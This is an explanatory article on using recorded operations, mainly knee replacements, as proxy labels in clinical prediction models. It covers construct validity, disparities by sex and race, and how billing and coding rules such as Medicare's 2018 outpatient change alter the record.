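# Recorded procedures as prediction targets in medicine: effects on validity and fairness

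## What is a proxy label, and why is an operation used as one?

A clinical prediction model is a formula that uses a hospital's information about a patient to estimate how likely an event is, such as death, a complication or a return to hospital. Researchers have also built these models to find people who need an operation. This is difficult because hospitals record deaths and operations but seldom record who needed an operation.

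A surgical clinic may receive more referral letters than it has appointments. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, describe growing backlogs of this kind worldwide, with staff who sort the letters by hand and vary in their judgement. The clinic wants to know which patients need a surgeon so that it can see them first, but it only has a list of past patients showing who later had an operation. A model trained on that list will estimate a new patient's chance of having an operation.

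A *label*, or target, is the recorded value that a model learns to predict. A *proxy label* is a recorded value that developers use in place of something they want to know but nobody recorded. The clinic's mark is a type of proxy label called a *procedure label*, which shows whether a given operation or treatment appears in the record within a given period.

### Training a model and scoring it

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a problem similar to the clinic's in *Repeated Internal Validation and Interpretation of Models Predicting Surgery*. Their data covered 905 adults who came to the emergency department of one South Korean hospital with an acute knee injury. For each patient they used nine *features*, facts available at the first assessment: age, sex, body mass index, how the injury happened, pain score, swelling, limited movement, triage level and X-ray findings. The label was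 1 if the hospital's own operative records and procedure codes showed a qualifying operation within 90 days, and 0 otherwise. The label was 1 for 163 patients (18.0%).

Supervised training means fitting a formula to examples whose labels are known. In logistic regression, one of the three methods that Hwang and colleagues compared, the formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … is a weighted sum of the features. The computer searches for the weights b that bring the probabilities p closest to the recorded 0s and 1s. To test the formula on patients whose data were not used to fit it, the researchers split the cohort into five parts, fitted the weights on four, scored the fifth, rotated through all five, and repeated the process 50 times. Each patient receives a *score* between 0 and 1. A *threshold* turns scores into decisions. For example, a clinic might offer an early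 appointment to everyone who scores above 0.20.

A model with a single feature illustrates how researchers grade such scores. In Hwang and colleagues' published counts, 109 of the 359 patients with a swollen knee had a recorded operation, as did 54 of the 546 without swelling. A model that used only swelling would therefore perform best by assigning a score of 0.30 to every patient with swelling and 0.10 to everyone else.

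*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Here 109 out of 359 is 30%, so the score of 0.30 matches what happened.

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a model flags. At a threshold of 0.20, the model flags all the swollen knees and so catches 109 of the 163 patients with a recorded operation, a sensitivity of 67%.

*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, with ties counted as half. Pairing each of the 163 cases with each of the 742 non-cases gives 120,946 pairs. The case has the higher score in 44.3% of them, the two tie in 44.5%, and the non-case has the higher score in 11.2%. This gives an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression with all nine features reached an AUROC of 0.762, and its calibration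 was close to ideal.

All of these figures depend on the label being correct. Hwang and colleagues could not see other hospitals' records, so a patient who had knee surgery elsewhere may count as a non-case throughout. The label was also 1 for both urgent fracture repair and later keyhole surgery on torn cartilage. The researchers write that their outcome reflects "observed institutional treatment behavior rather than a purely biological outcome", and they warn against reading the score as a judgement that surgery was necessary.

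### Four things that "need" can mean

The clinic asked who *needs* a surgeon, but "need" is ambiguous. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* identifies at least five interpretations of the word in health-care priority setting alone. For prediction models, the important distinctions are between how severe the disease is, how much the patient is expected to benefit from surgery, whether the patient wants surgery, and whether the patient received it.

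Severity is how ill someone is. Davies (2023) notes in *Medical need and health need* that a health need might be any shortfall from optimal health, or only one that medicine can currently treat. The distinction matters for surgery because a person can be severely ill with a condition that surgery can't fix.

Expected benefit is the improvement that an operation would bring. Escobar, Bilbao and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a second-generation appropriateness classification system for total knee arthroplasty*, followed 282 people who received an artificial knee in eight Spanish public hospitals. Using criteria drawn up by expert panels, they classified the operation as appropriate for 142 patients, uncertain for 90 and inappropriate for 50 (17.7%). On a pain scale from 0 to 100, the appropriate group started at 66 and improved by 43 points within six months, while the inappropriate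 group started at 30 and improved by 13. A label that records only whether a patient had the operation would be 1 for all 282 and would not reflect this difference.

Even so, many patients in the "inappropriate" group benefited. About 48% improved by enough to matter to a patient who started with their level of pain, compared with 66% of the appropriate group, and at six months the two groups reported similar pain. Escobar and colleagues leave open whether appropriateness should depend on how much patients improve or on the state they reach.

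Wanting an operation is different from both being ill enough to need it and having it. Lawford, Kiadaliri and colleagues (2025), in *Change in willingness for surgery and risk of joint replacement*, used Swedish registers to follow 55,059 people with arthritis of the hip or knee. Before and after a three-month exercise programme, each person answered the question "Are your joint symptoms so severe that you wish to undergo surgery?", which combines severity with wish. Seventy per cent said no both times and 14% said yes both times. After the programme, those who said yes both times had an average pain score of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those who said no both times. But after adjustment for pain and other differences, an estimated 53% of those who said yes both times had not had a joint replacement five years later, while 16% of those who said no both times had. The gap between illness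 and wish was wider in *Which disease-related factors influence patients' and physicians' willingness to consider joint replacement*, a survey of insured arthritis patients. Only 17% of those with hip disease and 14% of those with knee disease were willing to consider the operation, though many had long-standing and worsening symptoms.

*Attending to the micro in resource prioritisation* divides the route to a planned operation into six stages: the family doctor's referral, triage, the surgeon's review, consent, the waiting list and the operation itself. A patient can drop out at any of them.

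*Intention as an indicator for subjective need* describes Bradshaw's taxonomy of need, which distinguishes normative need (an expert's standard), felt need (what a person wants), expressed need (demand for a service) and comparative need (found by comparing groups that receive the service). An operation used as a label is closest to expressed need, but it records only demand that the health service met, so someone who asked for surgery and is still waiting is labelled 0.

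The clinic had in mind what is best called *surgical need*. A person has surgical need if they could be expected to benefit from an operation, whether or not anyone offers it, they want it, or it takes place. According to *A synthesis of recent analyses of human resources for health requirements*, some health-workforce planners use "need", "demand" and "utilization" almost interchangeably, while others insist that none of the three can measure another. Davies argues that when nobody has defined need, well-resourced groups can more easily get their claims accepted as needs, and poorer groups are easier to neglect.

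### Why developers choose operations

Operations are used as proxy labels partly because they are convenient. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Ground(less) Truth* that predictive models target labels that are readily available in existing datasets, and few events in medicine are as available as an operation. An operation has a date, so a developer can take features from before it and the label from after. It also has a code, usually because someone has to pay for it, so a program can find it in *claims data* (records made to obtain payment for care, with coded diagnoses and procedures) without anyone reading the notes. Operations are also numerous, and some registers record nearly all operations of a given type. The Swedish register that Lawford and colleagues used is 98% complete for joint replacements.

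Measuring benefit is slow by comparison. Escobar and colleagues mailed questionnaires to patients on the waiting list and again six months after surgery, and followed up with people who did not reply. They ended up with 282 complete cases out of 334. This approach also cannot measure benefit for people who never had the operation, so their benefit would have to be forecast or judged by an expert.

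An operation is also attractive as a label because it looks like an expert's verdict. A surgeon examined the patient, weighed the risks and went ahead, so the record seems to contain a specialist's answer to the clinic's question. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026) relied on this reasoning in *Evaluation of DeepSeek with a RAG-based knowledge base in preoperative assessment*. They asked versions of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to judge from 292 patient files whether each patient was fit for a joint replacement. Their "gold standard" was whether the patient had the operation, which they justified by noting that a senior surgeon and an anaesthetist had made that decision together. The best version agreed with the record in 58.6% of cases. It is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement was the model's error because, as Wu and colleagues concede, some operations may have been postponed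 for non-medical reasons and others may have gone ahead despite high risk.

Past decisions serve as labels outside surgery too. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) describe predicting historical human evaluations as a common strategy when ground truth is unavailable, as in hiring. Medical researchers also use other records of care as proxies. In *A Machine-Learned Comorbidity Index*, Baloch, Jha and colleagues (2026) treat hospital outcomes, such as intensive care, as signals of unobserved underlying severity.

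Studies therefore interpret the same label, a 1 for patients who had an operation, in different ways. Wu and colleagues took it to mean fitness for surgery. *Associations of the Need for Surgery in Emergency Department Patients*, a study of blocked bowels, took it to mean need, although it acknowledges in its limitations section that some patients may have had surgery they "did not unequivocally need". *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on the Management of Lumbar Degenerative Pathology* likewise describes a spine model as predicting "the need for surgery", though the model was built by comparing 80 people who had an operation with 60 controls.

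### The operation as a measurement

Social scientists have long had methods for measuring quantities that nobody can observe directly, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies those methods to algorithms. It calls the unobservable quantity a *construct* and the recorded stand-in its *operationalization*. A measurement model is the set of assumptions that links the two. For instance, socioeconomic status is a construct, and a researcher who uses income to measure it assumes that the two rise and fall together. The assumption fails for an artist with great wealth and a small income.

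Their simplest example is height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors average out to zero, taking more measurements brings the mean closer to the true height. On dating websites the errors do not average out, because men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more. Collecting more profiles makes the average more precise but leaves it too high, by a different amount for each sex. This is *label bias*, a systematic difference between a label and the thing it stands for, especially one that varies between groups. If equally ill people differ in their access to surgeons, a procedure label has the same type of error, and a larger database will not remove it.

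Guerdan and colleagues divide model-building into a measurement step, which links the unobserved target Y* to a recorded proxy Y, and a prediction step, which links the features to Y. A developer who trains on operations has in effect assumed that Y* = Y. Ordinary testing on held-out patients checks only the prediction step. It cannot check the assumption, however many patients are included, because Y* is not recorded for any of them.

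A proxy label can be partly checked by assessing its *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result. A procedure label is highly reliable, because two analysts who search the same records for the same codes will produce the same list. Validity is harder to establish and is, in their words, "always a matter of degree". They divide it into seven aspects, and a procedure label does much better on some than on others.

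Face validity requires only that the measurements look plausible, and operations easily meet this standard because most people who received a new knee had a bad one. Content validity requires that the measure cover everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach argue that care costs fall short of this as a measure of care needs, since costs reflect access to care as well as health. The same objection applies to operations. Convergent validity is agreement with another measure already shown to be sound. Escobar and colleagues' panel criteria could serve as that measure, and by those criteria only half of the people who received a new knee were clearly appropriate candidates. However, agreement between two measures with the same flaw is weak evidence of validity. Billing codes and operating-theatre logs will match almost perfectly, but both omit patients who never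 reached surgery.

Discriminant validity fails when a measure tracks something it shouldn't. If, among people with equally damaged joints, having an operation depends on insurance status, the label partly measures insurance. Predictive validity and hypothesis validity, which some traditions merge, concern whether the measure relates to other facts as the construct should. For example, people labelled 1 should have been in more pain beforehand than people labelled 0. Consequential validity concerns the effects of acting on the measurements. If the clinic books appointments by score, patients who resemble people who rarely had surgery in the past will wait longer, even if their joints are just as damaged as other patients'.

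## What decides whether a person who needs an operation has one?

A woman of 68 has severe arthritis in one knee, and a new joint would probably help her. Before a hospital can record her operation, she has to see a doctor about the pain, the doctor has to refer her, someone has to X-ray the knee, a surgeon has to recommend surgery, and she has to agree to it. In some countries an insurer also has to approve the cost. Then the hospital has to schedule the operation. Until all of this has happened, her label is 0, the same as that of a person with healthy knees.

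*Treatment propensity* is the probability that a person who needs the operation has it recorded. It is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given that the person passed the earlier ones, so small differences compound. In an invented example with seven steps, a 90% chance of passing each step gives a propensity of 0.9⁷, or 48%, while an 80% chance gives 21%. Two groups with equally bad knees could therefore differ more than twofold in recorded operations even if the gap at each step is fairly small.

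### Need, willingness and use in Ontario

Hawker (2000), in *Differences between men and women in the rate of use*, started with all 48,218 people aged 55 or over in two areas of Ontario, Canada, whereas most research on joint replacement starts with people who have already reached a hospital. According to Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *The Use of Hip and Knee Joint Replacement is Lower in Women*, 28,451 people took part in the first round of questionnaires, 2,411 with at least moderately severe arthritis answered more detailed ones, and 1,325 had a joint examination and X-rays. A person had a *potential need* for a new hip or knee if they had severe symptoms and disability, arthritis confirmed by the examination and X-rays, and nothing that ruled out surgery. Interviewers asked separately whether the person was willing to have the operation.

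By clinical criteria alone, 44.9 per 1,000 women and 20.8 per 1,000 men had a potential, untreated need for the operation. Adjusting for willingness to have it reduced these figures to 5.3 and 1.6, a drop of roughly nine-tenths.

The study compares women's and men's use of joint replacement with *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Women's odds of having had a joint replaced were 0.78 times men's, although women had more arthritis and worse symptoms. Women were as willing as men to have surgery, but their odds of ever having discussed it with a doctor were 0.63 times men's.

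Hawker concludes that underuse is more than three times as great in women, with 5.3 untreated women per 1,000 of the population compared with 1.6 men. Women also have more of the disease, so this ratio does not mean that a woman with a badly damaged knee is a third as likely as a similar man to have it replaced. The odds ratio of 0.78 comes closer to that comparison and indicates a much smaller gap.

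### Reaching a surgeon

A survey of 26,046 adults in south-west England, led by Jüni and cited in *Sex differences in the radiographic and symptomatic prevalence* (Faber, Macrae and colleagues, 2024), compared women's and men's access to care at each step towards hip replacement. After adjustment for age and severity, women's odds of having consulted their family doctor about the hip were 0.78 times men's. The ratio was 0.53 for referral to a specialist, 0.50 for having seen an orthopaedic surgeon, and 0.41 for being on a waiting list. The last figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.87), but the widening gap would be expected if losses at successive steps multiply. Women were as likely as men to have received drugs for the pain. The gaps remained among people who had seen their family doctor, and after adjustment for willingness and fitness for surgery.

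Race, by contrast, made no significant difference to referral in a study of 676 American primary care patients with at least moderately severe arthritis, 255 of them African American. In that study, *Clinical Appropriateness and Not Race Predicted Referral for Joint Arthroplasty* (Ang, James and Stump, 2009), clinically appropriate candidates were referred at almost twice the rate of others. But everyone in the sample was already attending a clinic, so the study missed people who cope with arthritis at home. *National Racial and Sex Disparities in Primary Total Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* (Thomas, Norling and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which Black patients described arthritis pain as something they simply had to cope with.

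Imaging is routine, but it can have a large effect on the decision to operate. *Determinants of demand for total hip and knee arthroplasty*, a systematic review by Mújica Mota, Tarricone and colleagues (2012), describes a study in which patients whose first X-ray showed definite arthritis had 8.6 times the odds of a joint replacement within six years. This can disadvantage people whose pain is worse than their X-ray would suggest. Faber and colleagues report that women tend to have more pain than men with equivalent X-ray changes. At the hip, most studies find visible damage more often in men and symptoms more often in women, and Faber and colleagues suggest that surgeons may therefore give men priority. Thomas and colleagues cite a finding that Black outpatients were less likely to have an MRI scan of the knee, but this is weaker evidence of a barrier to surgery because surgeons can usually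 plan a knee replacement from plain X-rays.

### What the surgeon recommends

An experiment in Ontario, published in 2008 and listed under Borkhoff in the review by Mújica Mota and colleagues, tested whether a woman's sex matters once she reaches a surgeon. The researchers trained one man and one woman, both with moderate knee arthritis, to give the same account of their pain, disability and past treatment. Two surgeons had confirmed that their disease was equally severe. Both patients visited the same 71 doctors, carrying X-rays of their own knees. The doctors had agreed to take part in a study of decision-making but did not know its purpose or which patients were part of it.

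Of the 67 doctors with usable data, 67% recommended a knee replacement (or, for family doctors, a referral for one) to the man and 33% to the woman. Forty-two per cent recommended it only to the man and 8% only to the woman. The odds that a family doctor would recommend it were twice as high for the man as for the woman. Among surgeons the odds were 22 times as high, but this estimate is imprecise because there were so few surgeons (interval 6.4 to 76). In earlier surveys, more than 93% of such doctors had said that a patient's sex had no effect on their decision.

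The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one patient of each sex, so any other difference between the two people, such as manner or voice, counts as an effect of sex in the results. The researchers checked for this with hidden cameras and found that both patients kept closely to the script, but they concede that men and women may present the same facts in different styles. Mújica Mota and colleagues gave the experiment three points out of four for quality and judged that it did not generalise, because it used standardised cases. It is still strong evidence that visits to a doctor can end differently when the clinical facts are the same, but the size of the effect across all men and women is much less certain.

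Which surgeon a patient sees also matters. *Evaluating the Disparate Use of Knee Arthroplasty Among Minorities* (Pagadala, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) covers 314 patients at one Chicago hospital who all met the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons' criteria for a knee replacement. The surgeons recommended the operation to 123 of them (39.2%). One surgeon recommended it to 58% of their patients in the study and another to 19%, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age, weight, other illnesses and background.

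Pagadala and colleagues emphasise a different result, that patients from more socially vulnerable areas had lower odds of a recommendation. This difference was significant only after adjustment (unadjusted P = 0.28), and the main analysis measured vulnerability for whole counties. Race and type of insurance made no significant difference. The evidence for variation between surgeons is stronger. That variation makes it harder to treat an operation as a record of expert judgement, because the recommendation depended heavily on which surgeon the patient saw. Some patients without a recommendation may also have wanted to wait, which the surgeon's note would not necessarily show.

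### Consent, approval and a free slot

Some patients who are offered an operation do not have it. In *The Effect of Sex, Race/Ethnicity, and Neighborhood Socioeconomic Disadvantage*, a study of hip arthritis at two academic centres, 79% of patients offered a replacement went on to have it, and women were less likely to do so than men. In the Swedish register data from Lawford and colleagues, about 20% of the men and 11% of the women said both before and after the exercise programme that they wanted surgery. This conflicts with the equal willingness of men and women in Ontario, though the Swedish question also covered severity, and these percentages are not adjusted for pain.

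Where a private or public insurer must approve an operation, its rules can prevent the operation at this point (see the next section). Money also has less direct effects. Mújica Mota and colleagues found some evidence that paid employment makes surgery more likely, and in most studies people with education beyond secondary school were more likely to have or want surgery.

The last factor is hospital capacity. Hospitals cut back planned surgery in 2020, and *Racial Differences in Utilization of and Factors Contributing to the Use* (Good, Krall and colleagues, 2026), a review of 229 American publications, reports that knee replacements from April to December fell by 36% among Black patients and 27% among White patients compared with earlier years. Patients' need for the operation had not fallen, so a model trained on that year's records would have learned partly from who got surgery when capacity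 was short.

### Rates by race, sex and region

Claims data show the combined result of all these steps. Skinner and colleagues counted 430,726 knee replacements from 1998 to 2000 among people in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Dartmouth Medical School announced the results in *Gender and Geography Increase Racial Disparities in Health Care, Dartmouth Study Shows* (2003). Thomas and colleagues used a national sample of hospital stays from 2016 to 2021 to calculate age-adjusted rates of operations in the whole population of each group.

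| Knee replacements per 1,000 people a year | Skinner and colleagues, Medicare, 1998–2000 | Thomas and colleagues, all ages, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 5.97 | 2.33 |
| Hispanic women | 5.37 | not studied |
| Black women | 4.84 | 1.31 |
| White men | 4.82 | 1.49 |
| Hispanic men | 3.46 | not studied |
| Black men | 1.84 | 0.54 |

The two columns have different denominators, so only the ratios within each are comparable. Black men's rate was 38% of White men's in the older data and 36% in the newer. Over the next five years, the gap between Black and White patients did not change significantly for knee replacement and grew for hip replacement. By 2021 the recorded knee replacement rates had fallen to 0.49 per 1,000 for White people and 0.27 for Black people, but the sample includes only inpatient stays, so it misses operations on patients the hospital did not admit.

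California Healthline's *Rates of Knee Surgery Vary Among Medicare Population* notes that Black and Hispanic Americans generally have higher rates of osteoarthritis, the main reason for the operation, so less arthritis cannot explain the racial gap. Insurance does not explain all of it either, because the gap also appears within the Veterans Administration, a public health system for former soldiers. Good and colleagues cite a study of 260,856 arthritis patients there, in which Black patients' odds of a knee replacement were 0.72 times White patients' after adjustment for other illnesses. At one centre with 5,284 patients, Black patients had the surgery at a later stage of disease, with an average physical function score of 33.5 beforehand, against 45.1 for White patients.

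Women have higher rates than men in every racial group in the table, which seems to contradict everything above. The comparison reverses only when rates are calculated relative to need, and then the result depends on how need is defined. Faber and colleagues estimate that painful knee arthritis is about 30% more common in women. If men and women with the condition were equally likely to have surgery, women would make up about 57% of patients. In England and Wales in 2022 they made up 55%, so by this measure there is hardly a gap. But the Ontario survey counted only severe arthritis, and found it in 6.0% of women and 2.8% of men. If that ratio still holds, 55% is far too low. Doctors do seem to treat some women differently from similar men, but it is unclear whether women as a whole now receive too few knee replacements.

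Where patients live also affects whether they have an operation, for reasons that have little to do with illness. Medicare patients in the Midwest had more knee replacements than those on the Eastern seaboard. Hispanic patients and Black women had lower rates nationally partly because they lived in places where rates were low for everyone, but Black men had lower rates than White men in nearly every region.

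*Understanding of regional variation in the use of surgery* (Birkmeyer et al., 2013) reviews why rates of common operations differ between regions. It concludes that differences in illness, diagnostic practice and patients' attitudes explain only a small part of the variation. Most of it comes from doctors' beliefs about when an operation is justified and from how far they take patients' preferences into account. These in turn depend on the supply of specialists, local training, financial incentives, regulation and the spread of new technology. Regions have *surgical signatures*, meaning that their rates for particular operations are characteristically high or low. When recorded surgery is the prediction target, two people with the same knee condition and the same wishes can therefore have different labels because they live in different regions.

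In *Who You Are And Where You Live*, Baicker, Chandra and colleagues found that unusually large racial gaps in surgery in Medicare claims were often the result of high White rates, not low Black rates. The highest rate may therefore not be the correct one. Some of the label's errors may be 1s for people who gained little from surgery, as with the knee replacements in Spain that Escobar and colleagues classified as inappropriate. Raising everyone to the highest rate would spread that error.

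### Informed refusal or missing referral?

Two hypothetical clinics are each responsible for 100 people who would benefit from a knee replacement. At one clinic, 40 people decide against the operation after hearing what it involves, while at the other, 40 people are never referred. If a 1 means that a person had the operation, both records show sixty 1s and forty 0s, so the labels alone can't distinguish the people who declined from those who were never referred.

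All 80 zeros are wrong if the aim is to find people who need surgery, but the zeros at the first clinic are right if the aim is to find people who would benefit from the operation and would accept it. A low ranking from a model does little harm to a person who has turned surgery down, but it means that a person whom nobody referred is overlooked again.

Much of the dispute over racial gaps in joint replacement is about which of these clinics is closer to reality. Hausmann and colleagues studied 120 African American and 337 White patients in Veterans Affairs orthopaedic clinics. Among patients of similar age and severity, the odds of a surgeon recommending joint replacement were 0.46 times as high for African American patients as for White patients. But according to Good and colleagues, 68% of the White patients and 49% of the Black patients had said they were definitely willing to consider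 it. Adjusting for preference raised the odds ratio to 0.69, which was no longer statistically significant. According to Medical Xpress (2010), the researchers concluded that patient preference has "unique importance" in these decisions.

That reading has support, but the study was too small to be conclusive. The interval around 0.69 runs from 0.36 to 1.31, which is compatible with either no gap or a large one. Preference on the day also did not fully explain who went on to have the operation. Among patients who received a recommendation, 45% of the White patients and 22% of the African Americans had the operation within six months.

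A harder problem is where patients' preferences come from. *Effect of a Decision Aid on Access to Total Knee Replacement* (Ibrahim, Blum and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial of 336 Black patients with chronic knee pain. One group watched a 40-minute video about all the treatments for arthritis, including surgery, and the other received a booklet that did not mention surgery. Within a year, 14.8% of the video group had a knee replacement, compared with 7.7% of the booklet group, so a single viewing nearly doubled the proportion who would be recorded as having the operation. At least some of the earlier reluctance was therefore not informed refusal. Oddly, the video seemed to work better for people who had been willing from the start, so it may have helped them talk to the surgeon as well as changing minds.

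Information can also lower the number of operations. *Current Status and Future Prospects for Shared Decision Making* describes two other studies in which decision aids reduced knee replacements by 14% to 38%, and one that found no significant reduction. In Lawford and colleagues' Swedish cohort, 16% of people changed their answer about whether they were willing to have surgery during the exercise programme. A procedure label therefore records what people chose with the information they happened to have.

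Trust in the surgeon can also affect the decision. *Healthcare disparities*, a survey of 738 American patients, found that Black respondents were twice as likely as White respondents to rate this trust as very or extremely important, and Hispanic respondents four times as likely. Researchers disagree about whether surgeons earn that trust equally. *Disparities across Diverse Populations in the Health and Treatment of Patients* reports that raters who reviewed recordings of office visits scored surgeons lower on respect and listening when the patient was Black. *Orthopedic communication about osteoarthritis treatment* found few differences by race in Veterans Affairs clinics. Good and colleagues report that Black patients are also less likely to have a friend or relative with an artificial knee. If seeing a good result makes people more willing to have surgery, low surgery rates in one generation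 reduce demand in the next, and the effects of past unequal access appear in the data as patient preference.

A label of 0 can safely be interpreted as the patient's choice only if someone recorded that the patient was offered the operation, understood the offer and declined it. Claims data do not include this information. Preference is also a weaker explanation for the gap between men and women, since the Ontario and English surveys both found differences that willingness to have the operation did not account for.

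### Operations that follow failed care

In the cases discussed so far, the disadvantaged group has had too few operations. But some operations are more common in people whose earlier care was poor, and a label based on these operations errs in the opposite direction.

A patient may need an operation because earlier care was poor, as can happen with *revision surgery*, which replaces an artificial joint that has failed. In the American joint registry from 2012 to 2020, Good and colleagues report, Black patients had a 26% higher rate of revision after knee replacement than White patients. In national hospital data from 2006 to 2014, their rate within two years was 13% higher. Black patients had fewer revisions in a third database, but it covered people who had gone home on the same day or soon after, who are probably healthier than average. The higher rates are probably due in part to where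 the first operation took place. Non-White Medicare patients in 2007 were twice as likely as White patients to have a knee replaced at a hospital that did few of them, and such hospitals have higher complication rates. A model trained to predict revision would score these patients as high-need. They do need the second operation, but some might have avoided it with better care the first time.

Amputation raises the same problem with more at stake. When surgeons remove a foot or leg from a person with diabetes, the reason is usually an ulcer, an infection or a blocked artery that other treatment can no longer control. Regular foot care or an earlier procedure to open the artery can often prevent the amputation. A group with poor access to such care is therefore likely to have more amputations and fewer artery procedures than its illness alone would produce. Using amputation as the label for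 severe arterial disease would overstate that group's illness, while using the artery procedure would understate it, even if both datasets covered the same patients. A developer also can't measure the bias for one operation and apply it to another, because Baicker and colleagues found that regions with large racial gaps in one procedure were no more likely than others to have large gaps in the rest.

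## How do payment and coding rules change what the record shows?

Suppose the 68-year-old woman with severe knee arthritis has now passed every step and had her knee replaced. Her label changes from 0 to 1 only if someone codes the operation, the code reaches the database the developer uses, and the developer searches for that code.

### From the operating theatre to the claim

After an operation, the surgeon writes an *operative note*, a prose account of what they found and did. A clinical coder then reads the note and picks codes from a standard list. The coder was not in the theatre, so they can't add what the surgeon left out.

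American coders use two systems to record procedures. Surgeons bill under Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), in which a total knee replacement is 27447. Hospitals use CPT for outpatients and ICD-10-PCS for inpatients (people they have formally admitted). Each ICD-10-PCS code has seven characters. The code for replacing a right knee with a cemented artificial joint is 0SRC0J9: 0 for surgery, S for the joints of the lower body, R for replacement, C for the right knee, 0 for an open operation, J for a synthetic joint and 9 for cement. For a left knee, the C becomes a D. One inpatient knee replacement therefore produces two claims, the surgeon's in CPT and the hospital's in ICD-10-PCS.

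England uses a single list, OPCS-4, to code both inpatient and outpatient procedures. A cemented knee replacement is coded W40.1, and the coder adds Z94.2 for the right side or Z94.3 for the left. These codes help determine what the National Health Service pays a hospital. The national hospital data leave out operations that patients pay for themselves in private hospitals.

In traditional Medicare, where the US government pays for each service directly, claims go to regional contractors, usually after the operation. These contractors check only a small percentage of claims against medical records before paying, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Other insurers deny many claims. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that insurers selling individual policies on the federal website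 HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from in-network doctors and hospitals, and individual insurers' rates ranged from 3% to 36%. These figures cover all types of care, so the rate for operations may differ. If a database holds only paid claims, a patient whose knee replacement claim was denied can be labeled 0 despite having had the operation.

### Operations that the codes miss or misdescribe

The most common gap is care outside the data source. Researchers often use traditional Medicare claims, but HME News reports that about 55% of people with full Medicare coverage now belong to Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the benefits. Someone who moves to a private plan in March and has a knee replaced in May will look in the traditional claims like someone who never had surgery. Careful developers remove people who leave, but those who stay are not a random sample. MedPAC (2026),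 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, finds that people who join private plans tend to cost less than expected from their recorded illnesses.

Insurers also pay a single price for several services, and some of those services then get no separate code in the record. Medicare's fee for a knee replacement covers the surgeon's routine visits for the next 90 days, so those visits produce no separate claims. Similarly, a surgeon who trims a torn cartilage and smooths the joint surface in one keyhole operation bills one CPT code for both. A developer who looks for smoothing by its separate code will miss that patient.

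Changes of code system cause sudden breaks in the record. On 1 October 2015, American hospitals moved from ICD-9, which coded a total knee replacement as 81.54, to ICD-10-PCS, which has a family of codes for it. A search for 81.54 finds nothing after that date. The change in how revision surgery is coded is easier to overlook. ICD-9 had its own codes for replacing a failed artificial knee, but ICD-10-PCS coders enter one code for removing the old joint and another for inserting the new one. A developer who searches only for the replacement codes will count these patients as having their first knee replacement. Revision rates differ between Black and White patients, so this mistake will affect the two groups unequally.

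The old code 81.54 also did not specify *laterality* (left or right). CPT 27447 still doesn't, unless the biller adds a two-letter modifier. If a developer links an X-ray of one knee to a later operation without knowing the side, a healthy left knee can have a label of 1 because a surgeon replaced the right one.

Generous payment can make a procedure more common. Skin substitutes are products that doctors apply to chronic wounds, such as bedsores and diabetic foot ulcers. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) calculates that traditional Medicare's average payment each time a doctor used them rose from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, while the number of people receiving them rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per 1,000. Severe wounds are unlikely to have nearly doubled in five years, and federal inspectors reported unusual billing patterns and several cases of fraud.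 If a model used these products as a label for severe wounds, its labels would partly reflect the price. Medicare cut the price sharply in January 2026, so the label may soon become rarer even if severe wounds are as common as before.

### Medicare's 2018 rule for knee replacement

Until the end of 2017, Medicare paid for a knee replacement only if the hospital admitted the patient. On 1 January 2018, it removed the operation (CPT code 27447) from its inpatient-only list and began paying for it as either an inpatient or an outpatient procedure (AAOS, *Removal of TKA From The IPO Effective January 1, 2018*). "Outpatient" here is a billing status, so a patient can spend a night or more in a hospital bed and still be an outpatient.

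Orthopedics This Week describes a study that compared knee replacements before and after the change. The share classified as outpatient rose from 1.7% to 17.1%. Patients also went home sooner in 2018, which could explain some of the rise, but the share increased even among patients whose hospital stays were the same length.

| Length of hospital stay | Outpatient status, 2017 | Outpatient status, 2018 |
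|---|---|---|
| Home the same day | 22.9% | 78.2% |
| 1 day | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 2 days | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 days or more | 0.9% | 3.1% |

Hospital policy played a large part in this. In a survey of 730 hip and knee surgeons summarised by Becker's ASC, 59.5% said their hospital wanted every Medicare knee replacement scheduled as an outpatient procedure.

The change was larger in Medicare's own national claims, where the outpatient share went from almost zero in 2017 to between 25% and 30% in 2018. The total number of first knee replacements, excluding the most complicated cases, rose by about 3%, from 257,000 to 264,000. A developer who searched only inpatient records would therefore have counted about a quarter fewer operations in 2018 than in 2017, even though the total rose slightly.

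Such a shift can make a sound model look inaccurate. If a model gave a group of patients a 10% chance of a knee replacement, and exactly 10% of them had an inpatient code for one in 2017, about 7.5% of an identical group with the same surgeons would have had that code in 2018. The model would then have appeared to overestimate. The rule probably also explains much of the steep fall from 2016 to 2021 in the inpatient rates that Thomas and colleagues calculated, although the pandemic contributed.

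Searching for both the inpatient and the outpatient codes solves the problem if the database includes both, but a list kept for payment may leave one out. For example, one Medicare scheme set a single price for a joint replacement and the care that followed, and at first it covered only inpatients. *Economic Impact of Outpatient Medicare Total Knee Arthroplasty* reports how the 2018 rule changed the number of knee replacements in that scheme at one teaching hospital.

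### Permission in advance

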